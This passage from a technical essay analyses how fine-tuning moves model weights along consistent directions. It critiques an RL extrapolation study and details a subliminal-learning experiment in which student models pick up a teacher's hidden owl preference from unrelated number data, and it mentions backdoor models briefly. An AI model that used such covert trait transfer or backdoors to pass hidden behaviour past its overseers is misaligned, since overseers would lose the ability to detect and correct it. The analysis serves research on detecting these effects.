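Extrapolation helped in every case, but the paper summarizes it as retaining about 96% of the final performance, which makes the two weaker results look nearly complete. The fit also used accuracy on MATH-500, one of the six tests. Cai and colleagues define relative accuracy using the fully trained model's score, which nobody would know at the 40% mark.

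The reported R² between the top output pattern and accuracy averages 0.91. This is weak evidence of a linear path, because the regression has thousands of variables and few checkpoints. If the patterns at different checkpoints were all perpendicular, the same type of regression would fit any accuracy curve perfectly.

*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) uses the SVD over time instead. It stacks a matrix's displacements from the early checkpoints, finds their first component and extrapolates the coordinate along that component linearly. For most matrices, a straight line fits this coordinate with an R² above 0.98. But a random walk would give nearly as high an R², 0.96, because its coordinate follows a quarter of a sine wave, which is close to straight. If real drift supplied half of the final squared displacement, the R² would be 0.99.

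Accurate forecasts of held-out later weights are much better evidence of drift, rather than a random walk, than a close fit to the early checkpoints. A random walk stops advancing along the first component of the fitted checkpoints once those checkpoints end, so a straight-line forecast would overshoot.

### A direction measured independently of the updates

Every direction so far came from the weight changes themselves, but a study of subliminal learning uses a direction from another source. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with a hidden preference, such as a fondness for owls, generates data with no visible connection to that preference, such as lists of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on that data can acquire the same preference.

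Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measured this preference with a readout c. It is a weighted sum of the log-probabilities that a model assigns to fixed answers to fixed questions. They set the weights before fine-tuning, by comparing the original model's answers under prompts that expressed the preference with its answers under neutral prompts. At each step k, they then calculated

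P(k) = ∇c(θ(k)) · [θ(k+1) − θ(k)]

which is the effect of the actual AdamW update on the readout, to first order.

This avoids the circularity of fitting a direction to a run and testing it on the same updates. The gradient of c changes as the model changes, but it does not depend on the next update. An update unrelated to the preference is as likely to have a negative projection as a positive one. P is signed, so it also distinguishes building up a preference from undoing it.

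| Teacher → student | c after 25 updates | c after 100 updates | Average P, updates 25–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen → Qwen | +0.91 | +3.26 | +0.0315 |
| Llama → Llama | +1.11 | +1.22 | +0.0020 |
| Gemma → Gemma | +1.35 | +3.65 | +0.0299 |
| Qwen → Llama | −2.88 | −2.73 | +0.0020 |
| Qwen → Gemma | +0.56 | +0.33 | −0.0041 |
| Llama → Qwen | +1.82 | +1.67 | −0.0011 |
| Llama → Gemma | +0.81 | +0.52 | −0.0040 |
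| Gemma → Qwen | +2.59 | +1.68 | −0.0119 |
| Gemma → Llama | −0.54 | −1.32 | −0.0105 |

*Owl preference, one training run per row. Values of c are relative to the original model.*

The sum of the projections closely matches the change in c. For Qwen learning from Qwen, 75 updates with an average projection of 0.0315 add up to 2.36, and c rose by 2.35. The average projection was positive for all three students learning from their own model, but for only one of the six learning from a different model. Each student traveled a similar total distance whichever model taught it, so the difference lies in the direction of the updates.

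Each row is one run with one random seed, and 100 updates are only about 6% of the length of the main experiments. The Llama results are particularly weak because Llama's average projection was the same on its own data as on Qwen's. Early movement was also misleading. After 25 updates, the Qwen student had moved farther toward owls on Gemma's data than on its own, but it then moved back.

The full-length experiments, with three seeds each, support the broader pattern. The readout ended between 6.8 and 13.1 for students taught by their own model, and between −2.9 and 2.2 for the others. Students taught by their own model mentioned owls in 7% to 29% of replies, compared with about 1% to 2% for the others.

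Liu and colleagues offer another comparison as evidence that weak effects accumulate. They scored each training example by how much likelier the preference prompt made it. This score correlated at only 0.05 to 0.27 with the example's effect on c in one step. When they sorted the examples into ten groups and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the group's average score correlated with the change in c at 0.77 to 0.85.

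However, the second correlation uses averages over about 700 examples. If the errors for individual examples are independent, averaging their one-step effects in the same groups would raise the correlations to between 0.78 and 0.99. The result confirms that a weak common effect survives averaging, but averaging within one large batch could reveal that effect just as adding up 200 steps does.

To test whether the drift causes the behavior, Liu and colleagues corrected each update so that the predicted value of c stayed close to its starting value. This reduced the Qwen student's owl preference from 15% to 0.3% and its whale preference from 27% to 0.03%. These drops are unsurprising, since c measures the probability of answers that name the animal.

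A related method, penalizing changes in c, lowered owl preference from 15% to 2.0%, but its effects were less specific. Penalizing a perpendicular direction left the preference at 13%, as expected, but penalizing a readout built from shuffled animal labels lowered it to 2.6%. The readout can also fail to match behavior. With whale data, the Llama student's readout rose by 4.3, but the student named whales in only 0.6% of replies.

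### Why fine-tuning may give cleaner directions than pretraining

Gradients from a narrow objective should have more in common than gradients from pretraining. In the worked case, each gradient has a cosine of 0.01 with the drift, and the drift takes 10,000 steps to become as long as the accumulated noise. With a cosine of 0.05, it would take 400. Pretraining also combines many tasks, whose contributions can partly cancel, as they may have done in Xu's multitask network.

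Small steps help because the direction that improves a behavior depends on the current weights. If the weights barely change, that direction stays nearly the same, so later gradients keep adding to the total change along it. Reinforcement learning fits this description best, since its average change per matrix is about a thousand times smaller than in supervised fine-tuning.

Weight decay also has less time to act in fine-tuning than in pretraining. In Xu's pretraining runs, it shrank the contribution of the initial weights by 93%. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix whose entries have a standard deviation of 0.02 has a length of 82. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a weight decay of 0.01, a thousand steps would shorten it by only 0.0008, less than a tenth of the average change that Cai and colleagues measured for reinforcement learning. At a weight decay of 0.1, the shrinkage would be 0.008, which is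 still tiny relative to the weights but almost as large as the entire change.

These advantages fade when fine-tuning is broad. The backdoor models learned mainly one new behavior, and a few leading directions revealed it. The publicly released chat models had learned many things at once, and the descriptions of their directions were much vaguer, with between 47% and 67% of the descriptions including the word "multilingual".
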